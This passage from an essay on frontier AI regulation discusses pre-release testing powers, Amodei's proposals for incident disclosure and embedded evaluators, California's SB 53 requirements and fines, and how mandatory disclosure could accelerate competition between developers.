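Deciding what counts as a pass is difficult. Lifland supports giving the government power to block releases and training, but expects disputed decisions because nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Without one, a government that dislikes a company could use the tests to punish it, and a government that depends on a company for military AI might pass it too easily. There may also be no law at all. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the new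 Democratic majority in Congress wants to act but may face opposition from the White House.

Tests before release also come too late for a model its developer already uses internally. Amodei's plan would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly and to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the company was telling the truth. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

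California already requires some of this. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in less than seven minutes. The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded challenger that has trained a dangerous model and has little revenue to lose.

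Disclosure can also speed up the race, because competitors may hurry if a leader has to announce that its internal model is far ahead of anything on sale. Telling a regulator or an embedded evaluator first would reduce this problem, but competitors would then have to trust the evaluator's word that the leader was keeping to its promised pace.
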